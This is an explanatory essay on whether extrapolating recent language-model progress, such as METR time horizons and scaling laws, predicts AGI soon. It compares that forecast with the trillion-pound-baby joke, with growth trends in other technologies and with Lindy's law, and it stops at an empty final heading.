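# Does the recent pace of language-model progress predict AGI soon? Trend extrapolation and the comparison with a growing child

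## The argument from recent progress to AGI soon

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

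Many people who expect AGI within a few years base their forecast on how fast language models have improved since about 2019. They plot past values of some measure of what the models can do, then extrapolate, continuing the line to predict later values. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this argument in its guide *Will we have AGI by 2030?*: "Simply extrapolating existing trends 1–5 years ahead could get us there."

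As of late 2026, language models work for hours with little human help and prove new mathematical theorems. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the best models in February 2026 succeeded in about half their attempts at software tasks that take a person 12 hours. In March 2024, the best models had that success rate on tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions made that January, mentions that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems by the middle of the year.

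### How the argument became prominent

The argument grew out of the "scaling laws" that a team at OpenAI described in January 2020. As MacKenzie recounts in *AI's Scale* (2026), the team found that its models predicted the next word more accurately as it increased their size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation ("compute"). The improvement was smooth, with no sign of a break at the largest sizes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said, more loosely, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. MacKenzie emphasizes that the logarithm implies diminishing returns. Each equal improvement requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so steady gains require exponentially growing resources. So far the resources have grown that way. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimate that training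 compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, used these regularities to forecast when AGI would arrive. Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his long essay, counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added the equivalent of another half. Aschenbrenner also counted gains from "unhobbling", which meant letting a model use tools, reason step by step and act as an agent. He likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student, and expected a jump of the same size by 2027. He thought this would plausibly yield models able to do the work of an AI researcher, and that accepting this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He conceded that the supply of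 internet text was running out and that progress would level off if nobody found a way round the shortage. The essay reached readers well beyond the field. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put "Trust the trendlines" first among its ten takeaways.

A year later, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) provided the argument's best-known chart. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. This length, the model's 50% time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart was still a main piece of evidence in 2026, when 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gave "that METR graph" its own segment.

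### The three premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. *Trend.* Some measure of AI capability has grown at a steady rate.
2. *Persistence.* That rate will hold long enough for the measure to reach a certain value.
3. *Threshold.* An AI that reaches this value is AGI.

If all of this is true, AGI arrives when the trend line crosses the threshold. A measure that is now at M and doubles every d months will reach a threshold of V in d × log₂(V/M) months.

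Kwa and colleagues work through a case of this kind with a more modest target than AGI, a time horizon of one month. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A month of human work is about 167 hours, which is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach one month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizon were half as long as measured, the date would be one doubling later, or about seven months. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later. An error in the threshold can matter just as much. If AGI required a horizon a thousand times longer than a month, models would need ten more doublings, or about six more years at the original rate.

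The conclusion needs every premise, including the trend premise, which supplies the rate to project. That premise is less secure than a tidy chart suggests, because capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on this problem, takes as an example the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The essay compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A straight line in such a score therefore doesn't show that ability itself has grown steadily. Time horizons are at least measured in hours, but each doubling need not mark an equal gain in ability either.

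If the trend does not persist, the measure will level off before it reaches the threshold. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* illustrates this objection with Tesla. Anyone who extrapolated the company's fastest years of growth forever would conclude that it will one day make up the whole world economy. Nobody believes this, because people understand what would stop the growth. On this view, a chart alone cannot settle whether a trend will continue, so forecasters must also explain what drives it and what could stop it. That is a fair demand, and the more careful proponents try to meet it. 80,000 Hours names the drivers of progress, chiefly investment in computing power and research on algorithms, and grants that they cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Progress will therefore slow around then unless AI has become able to sustain it.

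The threshold premise has a mathematical problem. As Kwa and colleagues point out, an AGI that could complete every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. A quantity that doubles every seven months never becomes infinite. Anyone who argues from time horizons must therefore either choose a finite horizon as a stand-in for AGI or expect the doublings to speed up, which gives up the steady rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found it unclear what finite time horizon, if any, would indicate even a narrower goal, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

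Changing the measure does not remove the difficulty of deciding what level counts as AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) considers extrapolating revenue. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and if that kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But the forecasters say it is unclear how much revenue amounts to AGI, and they prefer to extrapolate capabilities.

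If a premise is false, the argument fails, but AGI could still come soon through progress that no chart tracks. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI already does passably and badly for tasks it cannot yet do at all. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits question answering, programming and mathematics. A forecaster who extrapolated from AI's abilities in 2016 would have underestimated later progress.

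### What counts as AGI

The threshold for AGI also depends on the definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and are usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose definition instead required a degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built.

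Companies have since defined AGI differently. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind to "most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets this difference as partly political. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" and sets the threshold at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

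Researchers who try to make AGI measurable tend to start from human psychology. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The score isn't designed to measure economic value, so a system that kept good written notes might do most office jobs and still score below 100%.

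Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, and compare the AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. One standard is to beat the median person on all ten, and a much harder one is to reach the 99th percentile on all ten. They say that good tests are largely missing for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). So the chart that the argument depends on does not yet exist for AGI in this sense.

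These definitions of AGI differ so much that one system can meet some and fail others, a problem raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The paper recalls the 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Doing nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people is a stricter standard than matching the median adult and a looser one than matching a Nobel laureate, and a forecast for one of these standards can be years off for another.

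### Four shapes of growth

Whether the rate will hold depends on the shape of the curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant and it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out nearly exponential, then levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains that epidemics follow this curve because the virus runs short of people to infect. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter.

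In the table every quantity starts at 1 and reaches about 2 after a year.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | S-shaped (ceiling of 100) | Superexponential (each doubling takes 5% less time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 | 124 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72 | 995 |
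| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 | about 11,700 |

The linear column has fallen behind by the third year, when the other columns stand at 8, 7.5 and 9. A measurement error of 15% would be enough to hide the differences among those three, but by the tenth year the largest is more than a hundred times the smallest. The S-shaped column follows the formula 100/(1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ), where t is the year. Its inflection point, where the yearly increase begins to fall, comes after about 6.6 years, at half the ceiling. Early data reveal almost nothing about the ceiling, since raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes the value in year three only from 7.5 to 7.9. In the superexponential column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, so a time horizon that grew this way could in principle become infinite on a definite date.

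Real data pose the same problem and are also noisy. The time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 appeared to grow faster than the trend since 2019, but Kwa and colleagues had only six models from those years and could not rule out chance.

### Three expected paths

Expectations about the coming years fall into three groups. Under *sustained progress*, the rate of improvement holds or rises. Under a *gradual slowdown*, it declines over several years. Under an *abrupt slowdown*, it falls sharply within about a year. The rate of improvement alone does not determine whether AI reaches AGI.

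Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, attach numbers to similar paths. If progress continues, the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and if it slows, each takes 30% more. If it stalls, task length doubles once more and then stops growing. Over five years, starting from a seven-month doubling, task length would grow by a factor of about 380 if progress continues, 29 if it slows, 2 if it stalls and roughly 360,000 if it accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues, however, stop at tasks of one month because they no longer trust the measure beyond that length. They call the exact rates illustrative, assign no probabilities, and conclude that none of these paths can be ruled out on the evidence.

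One of the paper's figures is already out of date. The paper uses information up to October 2025, when the longest software tasks that models could complete took a little over two hours, so its scenario for stalled progress levels off below five hours. In February 2026, the longest tasks took 12 hours. Progress could still slow abruptly, but the slowdown would now start from a higher level.

The assumed path of progress matters more when the threshold is farther away. Going from 12 hours to a working month takes just under four doublings. That would take about 27 months with a constant seven-month doubling time and about 40 months under the OECD paper's rule for slowing progress, a difference of about a year. A threshold twenty doublings away would take less than 12 years at the constant rate and more than 350 years under the slowing rule.

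## The comparison with a growing child

Critics of the persistence premise often answer it with a joke about parents whose baby has doubled in weight in the three months since birth. The parents calculate that the child will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds at age ten. Much like the forecasters, they assume that a recent growth rate will continue.

### How the joke entered the debate about AI

People were already using versions of this joke in arguments about AI when Kelsey Piper's Vox column *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* (2024) compared it with the opposite mistake, underestimating growth. The International Energy Agency kept underestimating the growth of solar power for more than a decade, and in January 2020 the Washington Post called flu a much bigger threat than Covid-19 because far more people had flu at the time. Believers in scaling accuse their critics of underestimating growth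 as the energy agency did, while the critics accuse them of extrapolating too far, like the parents in the joke.

Piper thought that neither drawing trend lines nor mocking them could settle the matter. Forecasting solar power meant studying why panels kept getting cheaper, and forecasting Covid-19 meant estimating how contagious the virus was. Piper added that measures of general reasoning were too poor to support a trend line for AI. METR partly addressed that objection the following year, when it published its time-horizon chart.

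In 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, named the parents' mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy". He applied the name to a projection by the investor David Sacks, who had extended two years of Anthropic's growth and arrived at revenue of about $2 trillion in 2030. Marcus called this "a perfect example" of the fallacy and added that "most exponentials don't last". The label fits only loosely, because $2 trillion is less than 2% of the world's annual economic output. The forecast may well be wrong, but it isn't absurd in the way the baby's weight is. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* raises a different doubt, which is that revenue growth so far is also compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that are useful but do not lead to AGI.

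Marcus makes a similar argument about capabilities, using computer chips instead of the baby. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him describing the scaling laws as "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thinks the scaling trend has already begun to fade.

A reader of *What If?*, a series from the webcomic xkcd, asked how tall people would become if they kept growing at the pace of their first month until about age 20. A newborn is about half a metre long and gains 4.4 centimetres in that month. At that rate, a child would be about 1 metre tall at age one, 5.8 metres at ten and 11 metres at twenty. No human body could survive at that size. Under the square-cube law, when a body grows without changing shape, its weight rises with the cube of its height, but the strength of its bones rises only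 with the square.

The height version extrapolates linearly and the weight version exponentially, and this difference accounts for most of the absurdity. A gain of 4.4 centimetres is also a gain of 8.8%, and a child who grew 8.8% every month would be more than 12 kilometres tall at ten. A baby who gained seven pounds in three months and kept adding seven pounds every three months would weigh 287 pounds at ten. That is about four times the weight of a real ten-year-old, but much less absurd than the exponential result. The parents have only two measurements, which fit a straight line and an exponential equally well.

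### The sum, and how infants really grow

A weight that doubles every three months doubles 40 times in ten years. That multiplies it by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, so a seven-pound newborn would reach 7.7 trillion pounds. The joke's 7.5 trillion corresponds to a birth weight of 6.8 pounds. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the world population at about 8.3 billion, so the child would weigh about 900 pounds for every person alive.

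The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Marcus has the baby double in four months, which gives only 30 doublings in ten years. The child would then weigh 7.5 billion pounds, about a thousandth as much.

Real infants leave this path almost at once. Newborn boys typically weigh 3.3 kilograms (7.3 pounds), according to The Conversation's *Sixteen pound baby born in Brazil*. The reference text *Specific Aspects of Childhood Nutrition* gives a median gain of 0.9 to 1.1 kilograms (about 2.2 pounds) a month for the first two months, after which growth slows until puberty. By the formula maker Enfamil's rules of thumb, a child weighs about three times its birth weight at one year and gains only about 5 pounds in the year after that.

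| Period | Weight at start and end (pounds) | Average growth per month | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 7.3 to 9.5 | 30% | 2.6 months |
| Second month | 9.5 to 11.7 | 23% | 3.3 months |
| Third to twelfth month | 11.7 to 21.9 | 6% | 11 months |
| Second year | 21.9 to 26.9 | 2% | 40 months |

The baby gains as many pounds in the second month as in the first, but it is heavier by then, so its percentage growth has already fallen. Even at its fastest, the baby's growth is closer to linear than exponential. A 160-pound adult has doubled their birth weight only about four and a half times.

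To see this slowdown, researchers have to measure the same children repeatedly. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this for its growth standards between 1997 and 2003. The study covered 8,440 healthy breastfed infants and young children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. The standards for the speed of growth use data from 882 children in a group that researchers examined 21 times between birth and the age of two. The parents in the joke would have needed only one more weighing, halfway through the three months, to notice a problem with their forecast.

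### Why nobody believes the baby forecast

People reject the parents' forecast because they have seen other children grow up. All of the 8.3 billion people alive were once babies, and none of them weighs even one ton. A new baby belongs to the same species and grows by the same process, so it would be hard to find a better reference class (the set of past cases similar enough to predict a new one). AI has no comparable reference class, because nobody has watched an earlier generation of language models grow to its full ability. Forecasters instead use less similar cases, such as computer chips and solar panels, and their answer depends a good deal on which cases they pick. The one relevant precedent, the human brain, shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that today's methods can produce it.

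Biologists also know what controls a child's growth. *Specific Aspects of Childhood Nutrition* explains that nutrition has a strong influence in early life, growth hormone acts throughout childhood, and sex hormones modify growth during puberty. Even someone who had never met an adult could use the square-cube law to rule out a child 11 metres tall.

Researchers know roughly what drives AI progress and can name inputs that might run short. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* argues that Aschenbrenner underestimates two of them, energy and data. But a shortage limits AI less strictly than a body's growth programme limits a child, who has no other way to grow after puberty. A shortage makes further progress more expensive, so companies have a reason to look for a way around it.

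In *Something Has Gone Terribly Wrong at Anthropic*, the essayist Alberto offers his own growth as a warning, since he grew fast in childhood and then stopped at about 180 centimetres. He describes the industry's reply that technology, unlike a child, can start a new S-shaped curve whenever an old one flattens, and that a stack of such curves looks exponential from a distance. This difference is real, but it helps the forecast only if somebody keeps finding the next curve in time. Past success in finding new curves is also a trend, and it might not continue.

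Another reply relies on the number of trends involved. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* points out that several trends about a decade old, including those in computing power and algorithms, would have to halt to prevent very rapid economic growth. This argument would be stronger if the trends were independent. The same investors pay for the chips, the researchers and the experiments, so a loss of confidence among them could slow all the trends at once. The essay adds that progress would still be explosive if the trends slowed by a factor of five. Such a slowdown would greatly affect the date of AGI, however. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 35 months instead of every seven, models would need about 11 years just to get from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month.

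Finally, the baby's own record contradicts the forecast, since the baby's relative growth slows from the second month on. Time horizons, by contrast, grew faster in the two years to February 2026, doubling about every three months, compared with every seven months on the longer trend. Their growth could still slow later, following an S-shaped curve as an epidemic does.

### One doubling against fifteen

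The two forecasts also extrapolate from trends of very different lengths. The baby's weight has doubled once, while the time horizon of the best models has grown from about 2 seconds in 2019 to about 16 hours in 2026, or nearly fifteen doublings. A baby whose weight had doubled fifteen times would weigh about 230,000 pounds.

Measurement errors hardly affect the number of doublings, because getting either end wrong by a factor of two changes it by only one. Starting from a later model reduces it more. *Has the singularity begun?*, a Rational Optimist Society newsletter, starts from the first ChatGPT at 36 seconds and ends with a Claude model at 14.5 hours, which is still ten and a half doublings.

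The parents also go much further beyond their evidence than the AI forecast does. They have seen one doubling and project 39 more. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes between three and four doublings, about a quarter of the number already observed. If AGI required a time horizon a thousand times longer than a month, it would take 13 or 14 more doublings, slightly fewer than have been observed so far. That extrapolation is far less reckless than the parents', but it may still fail. If the parents had projected just one more doubling, they would have expected the baby to weigh 28 pounds at six months. That would not have sounded ridiculous, but it would have been badly wrong, because a real baby weighs around 17 pounds at that age.

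The length of a run depends on where the count starts, which is a problem for using Lindy's law to argue that a longer run deserves more trust. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a process tends to last about as long again as it has already lasted. A fertilised human egg weighs about half a microgram, and a newborn baby weighs more than six billion times as much. By the time the parents first weigh their child, its weight has therefore doubled more than 32 times in nine months, about once every eight days. Fewer than five doublings remain. Anyone who counted from conception would have had a much longer run of doublings than METR's to extrapolate, and would have been just as wrong as the parents.

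### A limit that early growth does not reveal

The joke is a counterexample to the general claim that whatever has grown fast for a while will keep growing fast. It doesn't apply to forecasters who also give reasons why the causes of growth will persist.

Critics can, however, make a stronger argument from the comparison, because early growth does not reveal the limit on an adult's size. Two babies may gain weight at the same rate in their first months even though one will stop growing at five feet and the other at six and a half. Weighing them more carefully would not reveal the difference, partly because the hormones that matter later have not yet had most of their effect. Language models could likewise improve at a steady rate for years while approaching a ceiling that depends on something nobody is measuring, and the chart would show little sign of it.

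But if early growth does not reveal the limit, it also cannot show that the limit is close or below human ability. A child never reaches 7.5 trillion pounds, yet many children outgrow their parents. For AGI to arrive soon, progress only has to continue until it reaches that level, and it could stop for good just beyond it. Critics who expect progress to stop sooner need a reason other than the comparison with a child.

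In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that language models are increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations, which people mistake for intelligence. If that is right, more progress of the same kind might never lead to AGI. The critic in Nautilus, by contrast, agrees that AI will be able to research itself and improve its own algorithms, calls the human brain slow and prone to mistakes, and objects only to the "intelligence explosion" that Aschenbrenner expects to follow. So a person can believe that AI has firm limits without believing that those limits are below the human level.

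Parents can look up the height of an average adult, but nobody knows what model size would correspond to human-level ability, either. The blogger Scott Alexander made a half-serious attempt at an estimate in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. Alexander suggested 100 trillion for the brain, but called this "the irresponsible answer" because brains do not map neatly onto artificial networks and nobody knows how to do the conversion.

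### Giving models school ages

Some people who expect AGI soon use the growing child for the opposite purpose. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, which presents AI as a pupil most of the way through school. Other pupils grow up and get jobs, so it seems natural to expect the same of AI. If a preschooler is about 4 and a high-school student about 17, the models aged 13 years in four. After another four years at that pace they would be 30, old enough to be experienced researchers.

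The comparison leaves out adulthood, when people's abilities level off. A child's abilities change enormously between 4 and 17, but nobody expects a similar change between 30 and 43. Equal differences in age therefore don't represent equal differences in ability, and no age represents abilities beyond those of any adult. Taken literally, the comparison would imply that AI will stop improving at about the adult level, which is not what Aschenbrenner wants to show.

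Describing a model by a school age also suggests that its abilities develop together. A teenager who can solve equations can usually also count the people in a room and remember yesterday's lesson. Models' abilities are much less even. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, notes that the best models solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems", according to R&D World. Greg Brockman, the company's president, says that one of its models took 12 hours to solve a problem a physicist had been working on for some time. He still expects even AGI to be "jagged", much better at some things than at others. GPT-4, which has been compared to a high-school student, scored zero when Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether it could store new long-term memories, which preschoolers do every day.

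Alexander once compared GPT-3 with an actual child by asking a five-year-old girl the questions that Marcus had used to test GPT models. *Gary Marcus*, a wiki page about their dispute, reports that she got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 was slightly less able than a five-year-old, because only one child took the test and the questions came from Marcus's lists of the models' flaws. The model's "age" depends almost entirely on the questions asked, and a test of spelling or general knowledge would have placed GPT-3 far ahead of her.

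A person's exam result is a reasonable guide to abilities the exam does not test, because people who have the tested abilities tend to have the others too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to making the same inference about AI, where success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not enough to show general intelligence. Their point holds whether or not they are right that models only approximate intelligence.

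Piper's *Where AI predictions go wrong* (2024), written a few weeks before the column with the baby, found both sides too confident. It endorsed Marcus's advice to read Aschenbrenner for the worry that the world is unprepared, not for the "sensationalist timelines". The models' uneven abilities are a specific reason to be cautious about those timelines. To do nearly all intellectual work, an AI needs even its weakest relevant abilities to be good enough, and a single school age hides those by averaging them with stronger ones.

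## How long other growth trends lasted

A forecaster who doesn't know what drives AI progress can still ask how long other trends lasted and how far ahead it was safe to extend them.

### Five well-known cases

People who trust trends often cite solar power, which has grown much faster than the International Energy Agency projected. In early 2016 the agency projected that the world would install about 50 gigawatts a year, with growth levelling out in 2017 and then declining, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). Two years later it projected a steady decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, compared the agency's projections with the real figures and found that every outlook since 2002 had assumed the industry "would hardly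 grow or even contract", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth?* (2017). In 2025 the world installed 634 gigawatts, nearly 13 times the 2016 projection.

Annual solar installations have now levelled off, at least for a time. They grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. For 2026 the agency expects a fall of 14%, as Øvrebø reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026), mainly because China now makes solar producers sell their power at market prices. It expects installations in 2030 to be no higher than in 2025. Other forecasters have started to overestimate installations. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 gigawatts for 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), but by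 late November 2026 it expected only 556. Even so, anyone who had predicted a plateau every year since 2002 would have been wrong for about two decades.

The United Nations has made a similar mistake about birth rates. It has repeatedly projected that declines would slow, but they have mostly continued at the same pace. Astral Codex Ten notes that the decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025 but continues in Colombia and Chile. People who extrapolated the trend have been right so far, but it can't continue forever because a birth rate cannot fall below zero.

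Sceptics were eventually right about airspeed records. As each technology reached its limits, aircraft makers replaced it, moving from propellers to jets and then to faster jets. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Alexander attributes this to the last technology reaching its limit and nobody having enough reason to pay for another. Someone extrapolating the trend would have been right through several apparent limits before being wrong.

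Moore's law is the greatest success of trend extrapolation. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a 38-year record of transistor costs. The cost fell by about 39% a year, or by a factor of roughly a hundred million over the whole period, which is about 27 halvings. Marcus compares AI's scaling laws to Moore's law as a warning, but Moore's law held for decades.

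The razor blade forecast was a joke from the start. In March 2006, soon after Gillette announced a five-bladed razor, The Economist plotted the number of blades per razor over about a hundred years. Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006) quotes the result. If the curve was a power law, a 14-bladed razor would arrive in 2100, but with only five data points it might also be a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Consumerist's *Gillette Razor Blade Hyperdrive* (2006) took this to mean that "hyperdrive" might be only a few years away. Sceptics were right about the hyperbola, and the power-law forecast for 2100 cannot be tested yet.

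These cases don't show how often trends last, because people chose them to make a point. Solar power and birth rates come from Alexander's mock hall of fame for premature predictions that a trend would level off, where first place goes to a curve that a team at Wharton fitted to AI time horizons. Someone with the opposite view could as easily list extrapolations that failed, such as those about razors and babies.

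### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

A fairer test makes the same kind of forecast for many technologies. Farmer and Lafond did this with the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each possible starting year, they calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

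They assumed that each cost follows a steady trend plus random yearly shocks. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m years of past changes, the expected squared error (in the logarithm of the cost) is then proportional to

τ × (1 + τ/m).

The error grows partly because new shocks accumulate, and partly because the forecaster estimates the trend from limited data, so a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up year after year. Once the forecast covers more years than the data used to estimate the trend, the mistaken rate contributes more error than the new shocks. The table gives the typical size of the error as a multiple of a typical yearly shock.

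| Forecast length | Error with 5 years of past changes | Error with 16 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The real errors grew with forecast length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Costs fell somewhat more slowly than longer forecasts implied, though there is less evidence for such long periods.

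One forecast for solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, used 33 years of data to predict the 2030 price from the 2013 price. Its central estimate was that the price would fall by about four fifths, with a 5% chance that it would be higher than in 2013. By the same calculation, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the forecast would be wrong by more than a factor of 2.8 in either direction. A trend can therefore be useful for forecasting even when the date of any particular milestone remains uncertain by years.

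The study probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They made that choice using the whole record, which no forecaster at the time had. They also found that the faster a technology improved, the less predictable it was. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about every ten months. AI time horizons have doubled every seven months, so if they follow the same pattern, they should be harder to forecast than any technology in the study.

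Costs also seem easier to extrapolate than quantities. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy production and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. According to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), solar panels met about 9% of electricity demand in 2025, and electricity is only part of all energy use. The extrapolation will turn out far too high, although the International Energy Agency's projections were far too low.

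Knowing one likely cause of a trend may not improve forecasts much. Engineers have long noticed that costs fall as factories gain experience, a pattern called Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on total past production were only slightly better than forecasts based on the passage of time alone. The two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

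### Lindy's law

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, τ/m is the length of the forecast divided by the length of the record. Lindy's law turns a similar ratio into a probability. It says that a trend that has run for t years will last at least s more years with probability

t/(t + s).

Under the Lindy effect, a trend has a one-half chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a one-quarter chance of lasting at least three times as long again. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the rule in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and the customers of Lindy's deli, according to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023).

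The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument for the formula in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years only if that fraction is at most t/(t + s), and the chance of this is t/(t + s).

Alexander applied the rule to AI in 2026, as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. Counting from 2019, the trend had run for seven years, so under the rule it had a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more. At the seven-month doubling time, time horizons would grow from 16 hours to a working month in about two years. Reaching a horizon a thousand times longer than a working month would take nearly eight years, and the rule gives the trend a 47% chance of lasting that long. The trend could also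 end because growth speeds up.

The parents in the joke have seen three months of growth and want to extend the trend by 9.75 years. The chance that it lasts that long is 0.25/(0.25 + 9.75), or 2.5%, which is low enough to reject their forecast without knowing any biology. This chance depends on the ratio of the forecast's length to how long the trend has already lasted. The ratio is 39 for the parents and less than a third for a two-year forecast about AI.

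However, the ratio doesn't rule out every silly forecast. In 2006 the razor trend had run for about a hundred years, so Lindy's law would have given it a 52% chance of lasting another 94 years, until the 14-bladed razor in 2100. People find that forecast absurd because they know how big a face is.

The percentages also depend on which version of the rule a forecaster uses. Ord points out that the formula makes the *median* remaining life equal to the present age. Mandelbrot wrote that the *average* remaining life equals the present age, which requires squaring the probability. Squaring lowers AI's chance of two more years from 78% to 60%, and the baby's chance to less than 0.1%. Alexander describes the rule in terms of the average but calculates with the formula for the median.

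### Restarting the clock

The answer changes much more if the trend began at another time. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If that began a new trend, it was only two and a quarter years old in December 2026. If a further speed-up began in October 2025, that trend was only 14 months old. But the computing power that companies use to train models has grown at a steady rate since the early 2010s.

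| Start of the trend | Length of run | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 8 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s (training compute) | about 15 years | 12% | 65% |
| 2019 (Alexander's choice) | 7 years | 22% | 47% |
| September 2024 (reasoning models) | 2.25 years | 47% | 22% |
| October 2025 (possible speed-up) | 14 months | 63% | 13% |

A later start usually goes with a faster trend, which needs less time to reach the same point, so it counts less against AGI soon than it seems to. If time horizons keep doubling about every three months, as they have recently, they will reach a thousand working months in a little over three years, instead of the nearly eight years needed at the slower pace since 2019. The chance that the faster trend lasts long enough is 40%, counting from September 2024, which is not much below the 47% for the slower trend. If the faster trend did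 end, progress might return to its earlier pace.

### Objections to using the rule for trends

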